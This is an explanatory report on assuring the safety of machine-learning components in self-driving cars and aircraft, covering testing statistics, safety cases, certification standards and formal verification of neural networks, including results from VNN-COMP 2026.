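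q(1 − d₁)^t₁ × (1 − d₂)^t₂ × … × (1 − dₙ)^tₙ.

Which method is better depends on where the fault lies. If it is equally likely to appear in every type of scenario, scenario-based testing is better only if its chosen tests expose the fault more often than random ones. If the fault affects just one type, the result depends on how common that type is. For example, suppose a tester has 10,000 tests and spreads them equally over 100 types, while the mile-based tester draws 10,000 scenarios at random:

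| | Fault in a rare type | Fault in a common type |
|---|---|---|
| Share of ordinary driving | 0.1% | 20% |
| Failure probability within the type | 5% | 0.05% |
| Chance that mile-based testing misses the fault | 61% | 37% |
| Chance that scenario-based testing misses the fault | 0.6% | 95% |

The scenario-based tester runs 100 tests of each type. Ordinary driving would supply about 10 of the relevant type in the first case and about 2,000 in the second. If the tests are divided equally among n types, scenario-based testing has the advantage when the faulty type makes up less than 1/n of ordinary driving. Zhao and colleagues conclude that neither method is always better.

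Finding more faults doesn't necessarily make the car safer either. Zhao and colleagues cite an old study of large IBM software systems in which more than 60% of the faults would each cause a failure only about once in 5,000 years of operation. Removing many such faults may improve safety less than removing one that causes a failure every 5 years, and mile-based testing is more likely to find that kind of fault.

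Deciding when to stop testing is also hard. Engineers often measure coverage, the share of their listed scenario types and parameter ranges that they have tested. But the way they divide a continuous quantity such as speed into ranges is partly arbitrary, and they can't tell from complete coverage how often the car will fail. To calculate that, they have to multiply each scenario type's failure rate by its share of real driving and add up the results.

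Importance sampling reduces the number of tests needed to measure rare failures. The tester selects dangerous situations more often than they occur and gives each one a correspondingly smaller weight in the final estimate. Suppose a stalled van appears against low sun in 1 in 10,000 scenarios, and the detector fails in 10% of those cases. The failure then occurs in 1 in 100,000 random tests, so the tester would need about 300,000 of them for a 95% chance of seeing it. If every test includes a van against low sun, 29 tests give the same chance.

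The overall failure rate from this cause is then 10% of 1 in 10,000, or 1 in 100,000. If such encounters are five times as common as the tester believes, the true rate is five times as high, and more simulations of the same encounter won't reveal the error. The method also depends on knowing how likely the tester was to select each case. A search program that keeps adjusting the sun and the van until the car crashes may find failures quickly, but the tester can't turn its results into a failure rate without those probabilities. If the program finds no crash, the car may be safe in those conditions, or the search may have missed the combinations that cause one.

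## What careful design adds, and what it assumes

Regulators approve airliners even though nobody has tested their control software for anywhere near a billion hours. They rely mainly on how engineers designed and built the software. The engineers wrote down what it had to do, worked out what could go wrong, and explained why the design would behave as required even in situations no test covered. This approach is harder to apply when part of the design comes from training.

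### The classical process

Two specialists in critical computer systems, Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, divide the process into eight steps. For the car, they would look roughly like this:

1. Describe the environment, including the roads, the weather and the ways in which sensors fail.
2. State what the system should achieve there, such as bringing the car to its destination.
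3. Look for hazards, such as a stalled van in the car's path.
4. Write safety requirements, for instance that the brakes take hold within 0.75 seconds of an obstacle coming into view.
5. Check that the safety requirements deal with every hazard.
6. Specify how the system will work.
7. Build it, and verify that the specification and the code satisfy the safety requirements.
8. Assemble a safety case, which argues that all this work is enough.

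Engineers repeat the steps whenever a change introduces a new hazard. If they add a fire suppression system, they have to consider what happens when it fails. They also trace the code back to requirements and show that any code without a requirement, such as the unused part of a software library, does no harm.

According to Bloomfield and Rushby, no accident of a modern aircraft has resulted from a failure of step 7, even though the industry relies mainly on code reviews, automated code analysis and testing, and uses very little formal proof. They trace the failures of modern aircraft to step 5, often combined with mistakes in earlier steps. Their example is the Boeing 737 MAX, whose designers had not dealt with the hazard that a single faulty sensor could cause the MCAS software to push the nose down. The classical process is therefore very good at turning requirements into code, but it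 depends on people finding the right requirements.

### How design evidence shortens testing

An earlier report, *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024), estimates how much testing careful design saves. If a system has run for n hours without a failure and the tester knows nothing else about it, the chance that it will run for another n hours without one is only about 50%. If the design work justifies 95% confidence that the system contains no faults, conservative Bayesian inference supports a prediction of about another 10n hours without a failure.

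This allows confidence to build in stages. An aircraft type may need 10⁹ failure-free hours over its life, but perhaps only 10⁵ in its first year, when few aircraft are flying. With the tenfold multiplier, 10⁴ hours of testing support that first year, and ten copies of the system can complete them in about six weeks. The first year's experience then supports the second, when more aircraft fly, and so on.

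Bloomfield and Rushby report that Philip Koopman criticises this method when it rests on testing and experience alone, but accepts it when there is justified confidence at the start. He also objects that early passengers bear more risk than later ones. Bloomfield and Rushby reply that the risk is tolerable from the start and falls with experience. As with road testing, a software update or a change in operating conditions can undermine the prediction.

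### The argument against trusting learned components

The tenfold saving depends on having good reasons to believe that the design is free of faults. Bloomfield and Rushby argue that nobody can currently have such reasons for a learned component:

1. Some systems must fail so rarely that testing alone can't establish their failure rate.
2. The remaining confidence has to come from understanding how the design works, because engineers must show that it behaves correctly in all circumstances, including those they haven't tested.
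3. Training adjusts millions or billions of weights until a network performs well on its examples. Nobody understands the result well enough to explain why it will also perform well on every similar input.
4. Engineers therefore can't give strong assurance for the learned component itself.
5. The safety of the whole system has to rest on other components that engineers do understand.

Whether the first premise holds depends on the required failure probability. Testing can support a claim of 10⁻³ but not one of 10⁻⁹, so the argument applies to a car's obstacle detector but not to a network that suggests music to the driver.

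The second premise is easier to dispute, because a mathematical proof could cover every input without giving anyone an intuitive understanding of the network. Bloomfield and Rushby answer that robustness proofs, which show that small changes to an input don't change the output, work only for relatively simple systems and not for a self-driving car's object detector. A robust detector can also be wrong, just as a repeatable one can.

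The third premise could become false. Researchers have linked some groups of artificial neurons to recognisable concepts, but Bloomfield and Rushby consider this far short of the understanding that step 7 requires. They also regard proposals for "guaranteed safe AI" as speculative. These proposals would combine a formal specification, a model of the world and a verifier.

They propose defence in depth, in which simpler systems guard the learned ones and the last safeguard is conventionally engineered. They compare this with a nuclear power station, where a control system runs the plant efficiently, a limitation system steps in if conditions drift too far, and a separate shutdown system stops the plant if both fail. Only the shutdown system needs the strongest assurance, but the limitation system makes disruptive shutdowns rarer.

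The remedy is harder to apply to a car because the guard also has to perceive the road. A conventional navigation system can tell whether a drone has left its permitted airspace. But if the car's guard checks the planner's commands against the detector's list and the van is missing from that list, the guard will approve a command that hits the van. A simple radar with emergency braking avoids this dependence, though it brakes abruptly and doesn't prevent every type of crash. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore suggest a second learned system between the main one and the emergency brakes. If the main system takes an object for a cardboard box and plans to drive over it, the second system might detect only an unidentified obstruction and change lanes early. This helps only if the two systems don't make the same mistake.

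### When two channels fail together

Suppose the car has two detectors, A and B, and each misses a van in 1 in 1,000 encounters. The probability that both miss it is

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B fails, given that A fails).

If detectors A and B each fail with probability 10⁻³ and their failures are independent, the probability that both fail is 10⁻³ × 10⁻³ = 10⁻⁶. If B fails whenever A does, the probability is 10⁻³, and the second detector adds nothing. If B fails in a tenth of the cases in which A fails, it is 10⁻⁴, which is ten times better than one detector but a hundred times worse than if the failures were independent.

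Two detectors can fail together without sharing any code. Suppose low sun affects 1% of encounters, each detector misses the van in 10% of those, and neither ever misses one in other conditions. Each then has a failure probability of 10⁻³. But both miss the van in 1% × 10% × 10% of encounters, or 10⁻⁴, even if their failures are independent once the sun is low. In general, if q is a detector's probability of failure in a particular situation and p is its average over all situations, then

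P(A and B) = p(A) × p(B) + Cov(q(A), q(B)).

The covariance, Cov, is positive when the two detectors tend to fail in the same situations. It can be zero or negative if their weaknesses differ, which is a good reason to pair a camera with radar, since low sun doesn't affect radar.

John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested the independence assumption on conventional software in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986). Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. They used the same specification but worked separately, and each version had to pass 200 acceptance tests. Knight and Leveson then ran every version on a million random inputs and compared the answers with those of a reference program.

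The individual programs were reliable: six never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1% of inputs. But two or more versions failed together on 1,255 inputs, when independent failures at the same individual rates would have produced only about 126 such cases. On two of the inputs, eight versions failed at once. Different programmers had made similar mistakes in the harder parts of the problem. The experiment used versions of one small program, so the tenfold excess can't be assumed to hold for others. The result shows that nobody can calculate the benefit of a second version by multiplying two failure rates, but it doesn't show that a second version is useless.

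Separately trained networks also tend to fail on the same inputs. *Beyond Accuracy* (Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann, 2020) measured whether image classifiers were right or wrong on the same pictures more often than chance would predict. If two classifiers are each right 90% of the time, chance alone makes them both right or both wrong on 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of pictures. Sixteen networks with different architectures made very similar errors, while the overlap between networks and people was little greater than chance. Adding a second network with a different architecture may therefore provide less diversity than the difference in design suggests.

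*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 language models. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different developers. Neither study measured detectors in cars, but a car's two detectors could easily share training images and labelling mistakes, and lack examples of the same rare conditions.

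Bloomfield and Rushby accept that groups of diverse networks are usually more reliable than their individual members. It is hard to estimate how much more reliable a particular pair is, because confirming a joint failure probability of 10⁻⁶ takes as many failure-free encounters as confirming that rate for a single detector. Some situations may also be missing from everyone's data. In San Francisco, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her under a driverless taxi operated by Cruise, which then dragged her several yards. Bloomfield and Rushby doubt that any test set would have included such an event.

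### What a safety case contains

A safety case brings the evidence from design, analysis and testing together in one structured argument. It has three parts. A claim states a property of the system or its environment, evidence consists of observations or analyses that support a claim, and the argument explains why the evidence and the smaller claims establish the main one. For the car, the main claim might be that it never hits a stationary obstacle that is visible from 30 m. Part of the case could look like this:

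| Supporting claim | Evidence | What could make the claim false |
|---|---|---|
| The brakes slow the car at 6 m/s² | Braking tests | Ice or worn tyres |
| Computing and braking begin to take effect within 0.35 seconds | Timing analysis and brake measurements | A processor delay outside the analysis |
| The detector never misses an obstacle on more than three frames in a row | Tests on recorded drives | Low sun or an unfamiliar kind of trailer |
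| The car drives only where obstacles are visible from 30 m | A map of permitted roads and a fog sensor | A parked lorry that hides the road ahead |

The argument needs all four claims. If the detector misses an obstacle on eight frames, the car uses up its time budget before the planner receives any data about the obstacle, however good the brakes are. Listing the claims separately helps a reviewer see which one has the weakest support. In this example it is probably the third, which is about all frames but is supported by evidence from only a sample of them.

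### Training data as the specification

The brake controller has a written specification, so an engineer can check its code against it. Nobody can write an equally precise rule for which arrangements of pixels show a van. According to the US National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a learned component's specification is in effect its set of training examples. This specification is always incomplete because engineers can't collect an example of every possible input.

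Engineers therefore have to assume that the network behaves smoothly between its examples. If it detects a van at 20 m and at 30 m, it should also detect one at 25 m. Small changes to an image can break this assumption. On RobustBench, a standard test in which an attacker makes such changes deliberately, the best networks had classified at most a little over 70% of the images correctly.

A network can also learn the wrong rule from its examples. The National Academies describe one that was meant to distinguish bears from dogs but identified bears by the snow in the background. To expose such a mistake, testers have to change the background and check whether the answer changes, because more pictures of bears in snow would not reveal it.

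Training usually minimises the average error, which can favour common situations over rare ones. Suppose low sun appears in 1% of frames. One detector misses 2% of vans in all conditions, while another misses 1% in normal light and 30% in low sun. The second has an average miss rate of

0.99 × 1% + 0.01 × 30% = 1.29%,

so training would prefer it, even though it is far more dangerous in low sun. The National Academies conclude that current learned components fall short of safety-critical standards because their statistical methods discount rare events and can't guarantee consistent performance in all operating conditions.

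They recommend dividing the operational domain into scenarios and setting an accuracy target for each. Developers then estimate how much data each scenario needs and, during training, give more weight to dangerous errors. A separate team writes its own data requirements and collects its own test data. These steps would expose the second detector's weakness in low sun only if someone had thought to include low sun as a scenario.

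The National Academies also want each component to report its uncertainty, and these reports have to be calibrated. If a detector reports many objects with 99% confidence, about 99% of them should be there. The car can then act cautiously when confidence is low. If it slows from 15 to 10 m/s because it can't identify an object 100 m ahead, its braking distance falls from 18.75 to about 8.3 m, and the detector gets more frames to identify the object.

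### Leaving the operational domain

A safety case usually covers only the operational domain, so the car has to detect when it has left that domain. A satellite position can show that it is on a permitted road, but recognising fog may require another learned component, which also makes mistakes. If fog appears on 1 in 1,000 journeys and the fog detector misses it 5% of the time, the car will drive in undetected fog on 1 in 20,000 journeys. A more sensitive setting would miss less fog but cause more false alarms.

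Unfamiliar objects can appear inside the domain too. A novelty detector compares each input with what the network learned in training and raises an alarm if the input is too different. But a network learns only the features needed for its training task, so the detector can miss a new kind of vehicle if the difference lies in a feature the network never learned.

Testers can withhold some known types of object from training and count how many the novelty detector catches. They can use that count to estimate how well the detector will work on the road only if they assume that unfamiliar objects there will resemble the withheld ones. The National Academies state that nobody can check this assumption before deployment. They want developers to keep collecting data on new objects and retraining the network, but every retrained version needs new evidence that it is safe.

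### Aviation rules in late 2026

Aviation standards traditionally require engineers to trace software from written requirements to individual lines of code. *Standards Developers Identify Concerns, Next Steps For Certifying AI* (Warwick) reports that in 2021 the standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE concluded that existing standards were inadequate for certifying AI in safety-critical systems. The demand for new rules comes from tasks that conventional software handles poorly. *Finding Common Ground For Airborne Machine Learning Certification* (Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, 2025) gives perception in poor visibility as an example.

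The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has published extensive guidance, but much of its framework is still at the proposal stage. Its second Concept Paper, from March 2024, covers AI that assists people or works with them under their oversight. EASA describes the paper's objectives as usable, but not yet definitive or detailed guidance. In June 2026, EASA (2026) released a proposed third issue, which adds reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and systems that operate with little or no human intervention. Comments closed on 12 August.

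A separate proposal from November 2025 contains detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the EU's AI Act. The trade publication Unmanned Airspace reports that EASA planned a second proposal for 2026 to apply those specifications to particular areas of aviation.

In a paper for a September 2026 conference, EASA (2026) lists the evidence it expects from applicants. They must define the system's intended function and the boundaries of its operational domain. They must also explain how they selected and labelled the data, show that the system performs well in normal, abnormal and borderline conditions, and monitor it after deployment. EASA would ask for less evidence about a software tool if someone fully and independently verifies its output. This is close to Bloomfield and Rushby's idea of trusting the check instead of the learned component.

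The operational domain is central to this scheme because it also guides the choice of training data, as *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) explains. If engineers describe the domain with ten quantities, such as brightness, rain and speed, and divide each into five ranges, covering the whole domain means covering 5¹⁰, or about 9.8 million, combinations.

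SAE and EUROCAE are writing a joint process standard for aircraft systems that use machine learning (ARP6983 at SAE, ED-324 at EUROCAE). It concerns evidence about how a company develops and checks the learned component, including its data. EUROCAE opened a draft for consultation in August 2025. The committee's slides from that month gave a publication target of June 2026 (SAE International and EUROCAE, 2025), while a EUROCAE page lists the document as a draft with a target of 31 December 2026.

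In *Recommendations on Evidence and Process for Certification of Learning-enabled Components*, NASA researchers Agogino, Brat and colleagues (2024) describe such evidence in more detail to help regulators and standards committees. They consider networks that don't change after training. They want evidence that the data are representative, relevant, complete and accurate, and they want developers to measure performance during training, after training and again after converting the network into the program that will run on the aircraft. The last measurement matters because, as with the car's detector, a different chip can change a score near the threshold. Agogino and colleagues don't specify how much evidence is enough for a given level of danger, so a developer can't yet use their list to decide when to stop gathering it.

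### Road standards

Carmakers already have a document on the subject, ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence*, published in December 2024. It is a publicly available specification, which ISO can issue before there is agreement on a full international standard. It supplements ISO 26262, which covers faults in a car's electronics, and ISO 21448, which covers hazards that arise without a fault because the system isn't good enough for the situation, such as a detector missing a van in low sun.

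Under ISO/PAS 8800, developers have to derive requirements for the AI component from the safety requirements of the whole vehicle. They also have to specify the data sets and look for gaps in them, test the component, monitor it in use, and combine the results in a safety argument. It doesn't set a failure rate that every detector has to meet, so developers still have to justify accepting a particular result.

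UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, is built around the safety case and requires developers to keep checking it after deployment. They do this with safety performance indicators, which measure whether the smaller claims in the case hold in practice. Suppose one claim is that every car always stays at least a metre from pedestrians. If one car often comes closer, its sensor may be dirty or faulty. If the whole fleet does, the design or the safety case is probably wrong, and the company can find this out before a car hits anyone.

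## What can be proved about a neural network

Tests on sampled frames only weakly support the safety case's claim about the detector. A mathematical proof can cover every frame in a set far too large to test. Programs called verifiers search for such proofs. How well a proof applies to the car depends on which frames it covers and how closely the network in the proof matches the program on the chip.

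### Stating the problem

Let f be the function that the network computes, X a set of inputs and Y a set of acceptable outputs. The verifier tries to establish that

for every x in X: f(x) is in Y.

For the detector, X might contain every frame that differs from one saved frame by at most two grey levels in each pixel. Y might contain every output in which the van's score is at least 0.5. If each frame has a million pixels, with five possible values for each pixel, X contains about 10 to the power of 699,000 frames.

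*On the Verification of ML Systems and Models*, by Dolcetti, Arceri and colleagues, distinguishes complete from incomplete verification methods. Given enough time, a complete method either proves the property or finds a counterexample, which is an input in X whose output lies outside Y. An incomplete method is faster and can handle larger networks, but it may fail to prove a property that is true.

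### Calculating bounds by hand

Consider a tiny network that measures the contrast between two pixels with brightness x₁ and x₂, each between 0 and 1. It has two rectified units (ReLUs), which leave positive numbers unchanged and replace negative ones with zero:

h₁ = max(0, x₁ − x₂)

h₂ = max(0, x₂ − x₁)

y = h₁ + h₂.

Suppose the specification requires y ≤ 1.5. The simplest way to check this is interval bound propagation, which calculates a range for each quantity in turn:

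1. Both x₁ − x₂ and x₂ − x₁ lie between −1 and 1.
2. After rectification, h₁ and h₂ each lie between 0 and 1.
3. Their sum y therefore lies between 0 and 2.

This result is sound, because y never leaves the range, but it doesn't prove that y ≤ 1.5, even though the true maximum is 1. The third step adds the largest values of h₁ and h₂, which can't occur together because h₁ is 1 only when x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, and then h₂ is 0.

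Splitting the problem into two cases removes the overestimate. If x₁ ≥ x₂, then h₂ = 0 and y = x₁ − x₂. If x₁ < x₂, then h₁ = 0 and y = x₂ − x₁. In both cases y is at most 1, so the property holds for every input.

A verifier can also split the input ranges. Halving both ranges gives four boxes, and interval propagation gives y ≤ 1 in each. This works well for a network with a few inputs, but a 32 by 32 pixel colour image has 3,072 inputs, and halving each range would give 2³⁰⁷² boxes. Verifiers for image networks therefore usually split on the units instead.

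Better bounds reduce the need for splitting. When z lies between −1 and 1, max(0, z) is never more than (z + 1) ÷ 2. Applying this to both units gives

y ≤ (x₁ − x₂ + 1) ÷ 2 + (x₂ − x₁ + 1) ÷ 2 = 1.

The pixel values cancel, and the bound is exact without any splitting. In deeper networks, such linear bounds usually leave some overestimate.

### Why exact checking is hard

Each rectified unit either passes its input on or outputs zero, so a network with 300 units has up to 2³⁰⁰, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, combinations of active and inactive units. Good bounds on the units' inputs rule out most of these combinations, but no known method does so quickly for every network. *Reluplex* (Katz et al., 2017) showed that exact checking is NP-complete for networks of rectified units. A proposed counterexample is quick to check, but a fast method for finding one in any network that has one would also solve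 many other problems with no known fast method.

One of those problems is a logic puzzle called 3-SAT. It asks whether some choice of true and false for a set of variables satisfies a list of clauses, such as "a or b or not c". A network can represent the puzzle as follows:

1. Each variable becomes an input between 0 (false) and 1 (true).
2. The clause "a or b or not c" becomes the unit max(0, c − a − b). With inputs of 0 or 1, this equals 1 if the clause is false and 0 if it is true.
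3. Each variable x also contributes x − max(0, 2x − 1), which is zero when x is exactly 0 or 1 and positive in between.
4. The output is the sum of all these terms.

The output reaches zero only if the puzzle has a solution. Proving that the output is always positive therefore means proving that the puzzle has no solution.

NP-completeness concerns the hardest cases, and many actual cases are easier. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that four verifiers correctly answered all 100 puzzles, each with up to 100 variables, that had been translated into networks in a similar way.

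### How verifiers search

The best verifiers combine linear bounds with splitting, in a method called branch and bound:

1. Search for a counterexample by repeatedly changing the input in the direction that makes the output worse.
2. If the search finds none, calculate bounds on the output. If the bounds lie inside Y, the property holds.
3. Otherwise, split the problem in two, either by halving an input range or by assuming that one unit is active in one part and zero in the other.
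4. Repeat these steps for each part until every part has a proof, a counterexample appears or time runs out.

At VNN-COMP, verifiers compete on the same problems with fixed time limits. The 2026 winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, or 94%. It proved 1,982 properties and found counterexamples to 1,182. Almost a third of the problems came from one set of very small text classifiers, and without them the share falls to 91%. Its results varied widely between sets:

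| Network | Weights | Property | Proved | Refuted | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | Advice is acceptable in given situations | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Text classifier | 4,000 | Rewording a sentence doesn't change its class | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| Vision transformer | 68,000–76,000 | Small pixel changes don't change the answer | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic-sign classifier | 0.9–1.8 million | Small pixel changes don't change the answer | 0 | 36 | 9 |
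| CIFAR-100 image classifier | 2.5–3.8 million | Small pixel changes don't change the answer | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | Small pixel changes don't change the answer | 18 | 0 | 0 |

The ACAS Xu networks show how much verifiers have improved. When researchers first checked properties of these networks, the calculations took between seconds and days, and some never finished. In 2026, three verifiers solved all 186 problems with a limit of 116 seconds per problem.

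The difficulty of verifying a network depends on more than its size. VGG-16 has about 2,000 times as many weights as the vision transformers, but some of its 18 problems allow only a single pixel to change. The transformers also contain functions that are more complicated than rectified units and harder to bound tightly.

The competition also included 72 problems about a simplified version of YOLO, an object detector like the one in the car. It takes images of 52 by 52 pixels, and its main part is much smaller than the original's. The property holds if at least one of the detector's boxes still identifies the same object after any small change to the pixels. The winner proved the property for 66 problems and left 6 unsolved.

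These shares don't show how often a proof would succeed on an ordinary image, because the organisers of several sets removed the easiest cases. A better guide is certified accuracy, the share of test images that a network classifies correctly and for which a verifier proves that small changes can't alter the answer. Ladner and colleagues give figures for networks trained to make such proofs easier. On CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, one network classified 83.5% of 10,000 images correctly and had a certified accuracy of 66.0% for changes of up to two grey levels. Another network, trained to withstand changes of up to eight levels, classified only 57.2% correctly and had a certified accuracy of 35.5%. A detector trained to be easier to verify may therefore miss more vans.

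### Mistakes in the verifier

Verifiers are programs and can contain bugs. In the main track, the organisers counted 94 incorrect or improperly documented answers from NeuralSAT, which came fourth overall, and one from the winner. ACT reported proofs of all 200 vision-transformer properties, while the next best verifier proved 123. Ladner and colleagues warn that this set may not reveal unsound answers, because its designers had removed most cases with a counterexample. ACT gave ten incorrect answers on other sets, which is a reason to doubt its perfect score.

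The runner-up, Vibecheck, solved 3,108 problems with no recorded errors, although its developers created it in two months with the AI programming tool Claude Code. Agreement between independently written verifiers is useful evidence, but they could all make the same mistake. The competition's organisers hope eventually to require each verifier to write out its proof. A much simpler program could then check the proof, and engineers would have to trust only that program.

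### When the output changes the next input

A proof about one frame doesn't show that the car is safe, because the network's output affects how the car moves and therefore what the camera sees next. To prove that this closed loop is safe, engineers calculate a set that contains every state the car could reach after one step, use it as the starting set for the next step, and repeat. If a set is too large, the next calculation also starts from states the car can't reach.

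For example, suppose a network steers the car towards the centre of its lane. If e is the car's offset from the centre in metres and u is the correction, the next offset is

e′ = e − u.

Suppose the network's correction u always cancels half the offset e, so the offset halves at each step. If the car starts within 1 m of the centre, u lies between −0.5 and 0.5. Interval arithmetic treats e and u as unrelated, so it gives a range from −1.5 to 1.5 for the next offset. The calculated range grows by half at every step. After ten steps, it extends almost 58 m to each side, although the car is within 1 mm of the centre.

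A verifier can fix this by tracking how the correction depends on the offset. Suppose it proves that the correction differs from e ÷ 2 by at most 0.05 m whenever the car is within 1 m of the centre. Then e′ also differs from e ÷ 2 by at most 0.05 m. The offset is at most 0.55 m after one step and 0.325 m after two, and this bound approaches 0.1 m with further steps.

The 2026 VNN-COMP problems include this kind of check for a network that steers an aircraft along a taxiway from camera images. The inputs are the aircraft's distance from the centre line, its heading error and two numbers that represent changes in the surroundings. A second network turns these four numbers into an image for the steering network. Verifiers had to determine whether the steering command stays within a set margin of a linear formula. Nine verifiers solved all 60 problems, and the property was true in 59 and false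 in one. Where the property holds, engineers can calculate the aircraft's path using the formula and its margin instead of the network.

The ACAS Xu proofs show that the network gives acceptable advice in particular situations, but not that two aircraft stay apart throughout an encounter. Separation also depends on how the aircraft respond and what advice the network gives next.

Checking one step is sometimes enough to prove safety for an unlimited time. In the steering example, every offset of up to 1 m leads to an offset of at most 0.55 m after one step, so a car that starts within 1 m of the centre always stays within 1 m. Twelve of the competition's problems use this idea to test whether a control system that starts in a safe region always remains there, covering every state within fixed limits. Three verifiers solved all twelve, proving six properties and refuting six. Two verifiers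 solved all of another 80 problems about the stability of a small quadrotor drone, while the third best solved nine. Those 80 problems also use a neural network to approximate the drone's physics, so the proofs apply to the real drone only if that approximation is accurate enough.

A separate annual competition, ARCH-COMP, has a category for neural networks that control physical systems. These problems usually describe the physical system with differential equations (*Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, 2025). The *ARCH-COMP24 Category Report* (2024) describes better results than in the previous year and calculations up to ten times faster. One of the faster cases was TORA, a standard problem in which a rotating weight steadies an oscillating cart. Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026) cover the latest round in the *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*.

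### Real numbers and rounded numbers

Many verifiers model the network with exact real numbers, but the car's chip rounds its results. A verifier may therefore prove that the van's score is at least 0.5 in exact arithmetic, while the chip calculates 0.498. Kai Jia and Martin Rinard demonstrated this problem in 2021 by finding inputs for which rounding made a network's output contradict a complete verifier's result.

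The 2026 competition produced a similar conflict. On 50 problems about adaptive cruise control, α,β-CROWN reported 34 proofs and 16 counterexamples, while Vibecheck and another verifier, PyRAT, each reported 17 counterexamples. Since 34 + 17 is 51, one more than the number of problems, at least one problem received both a proof and a counterexample, but the organisers penalised nobody.

The likely reason is a rule for borderline cases. The organisers test every counterexample by running the network in a fixed software environment. If the output falls short of a violation by no more than 10⁻⁴, the verifier that submitted the counterexample still gets its points, but the counterexample doesn't overturn another verifier's proof. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that even a fixed environment can't settle such cases for every other implementation.

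Engineers can allow for rounding by proving a stronger property. If rounding never changes the score by more than 0.001, they can prove that the exact score is at least 0.501. For a sum of n numbers, the rounding error in any order is at most about

n × r × S,

where r is the largest relative error of a single rounding and S is the sum of the numbers' absolute values. If n is 1,000 and S is 10, the bound is about 0.0006 in FP32. If the chip added the numbers in BF16, the bound would be about 40, which is useless for a score between 0 and 1. Errors also carry over from one layer to the next, so the margin for a deep network can be much larger than for one sum.

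PyRAT accounts for rounding in its own calculations when it runs on an ordinary processor, but engineers still have to show that its bounds cover the order in which the car's chip adds numbers. They can instead convert the network to integer arithmetic and verify that version directly. The proof and the program then use the same arithmetic, although the conversion may slightly change the network's accuracy.

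### Defining a pedestrian

A verifier needs a precise specification, but a pedestrian has no exact definition in pixels. In *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* (2023), Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues describe how formal specifications work around this. One specification for an unmanned aircraft includes the statement that an intruder is more than 250 units away, but doesn't account for sensor errors in that distance. Another includes a statement meaning "x is a pedestrian", which refers to what is actually on the road. A verifier given only pixels can't check whether such a statement is true.

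The usual way to avoid defining a pedestrian in general is to have a person label one image as a pedestrian, then prove that the network's output stays the same under small changes to that image. The proof depends on the label, so if the person misses a pedestrian in low sun, a verifier may prove that the network also misses her in every slightly altered version of the image.

A generator network allows a more direct specification, stated in metres instead of pixels. One set of VNN-COMP problems uses a generator that draws a vehicle at a chosen distance ahead of the car and a second network that estimates the distance from the picture. The verifier checks whether the estimate stays close to the chosen distance for every picture the generator can draw within given limits. The two best verifiers proved 8 of the 21 properties and refuted 12. A proof covers only pictures that the generator can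 produce, so it doesn't cover low sun if the generator never learned to draw it.

Engineers can also write the specification for the whole machine. According to *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026), specifications for neural controllers often concern the states of the physical system. "The gap to the nearest obstacle stays above zero" is precise and doesn't require defining what a pedestrian looks like. But proving it for a car that detects obstacles with a camera requires an assumption about how often, or for how long, the detector can be wrong.

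### Images outside the proof

Most robustness proofs cover only small neighbourhoods around sampled images. One VNN-COMP set tests image classifiers against camera movements as small as a hundredth of a millimetre. Several verifiers proved 93 of its 100 properties. A car at 15 m/s moves a hundredth of a millimetre in less than a millionth of a second, so the next frame, a tenth of a second later, is far outside such a neighbourhood. Proofs around a million saved frames may therefore not cover the first frame of a new drive.

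For networks with only a few input variables, verifiers can sometimes cover every input in the operational domain. They did this in the safe-region problems for systems with two to six state variables. A network that takes camera images has too many input variables for this. Most combinations of pixels also aren't pictures of roads, so engineers would first have to define which images belong in the domain.

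For cameras, the best available guarantee is statistical. If engineers draw 3,000 frames at random from real driving and a verifier proves the detector robust around every one, the failure-free bound gives 95% confidence that the proof would fail on fewer than 1 in 1,000 new frames from the same conditions. This is stronger than testing the same frames, because each proof covers a whole neighbourhood of images around the frame. But the conclusion about new frames still depends on the sample, so it has the same weaknesses as other tests, including correlated frames and changes in the weather.

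### Which guarantee is achievable

Bensalem and colleagues conclude that engineers should aim for a statistical guarantee on a network combined with a runtime monitor. They compare three kinds of guarantee. A deterministic guarantee states that the system never fails, and they consider it infeasible in practice because the environment is uncertain. A probabilistic guarantee states how likely the system is to avoid failure, but they know of no practical method that makes such guarantees tight. A statistical guarantee is weaker and has the form

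P(error ≤ ε) > 1 − δ.

ε is the largest acceptable error rate and δ is the accepted risk that the data were misleading. With ε = 0.001 and δ = 0.05, engineers could be 95% confident that the detector is wrong on at most 1 frame in 1,000.

They don't expect to achieve this for the network alone, because its failures are too easy to find. Their monitor would compare each new frame with recorded ones:

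1. Engineers record the network's internal values on many frames and note whether each answer was correct.
2. They group similar records and draw a box around each group.
3. For each box, they use the number of records to calculate a limit on the error rate.
4. They also estimate how often a new frame will fall inside one of the boxes.
5. On the road, the monitor accepts an answer if the frame falls in a box of correct answers and rejects it if the frame falls in a box of wrong ones.

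The fourth step matters as much as the third, because a monitor that rejected every frame would be safe but useless. Bensalem and colleagues leave the calculation that combines the two estimates to future work, so they propose a way to obtain a guarantee but don't demonstrate one on a working system.

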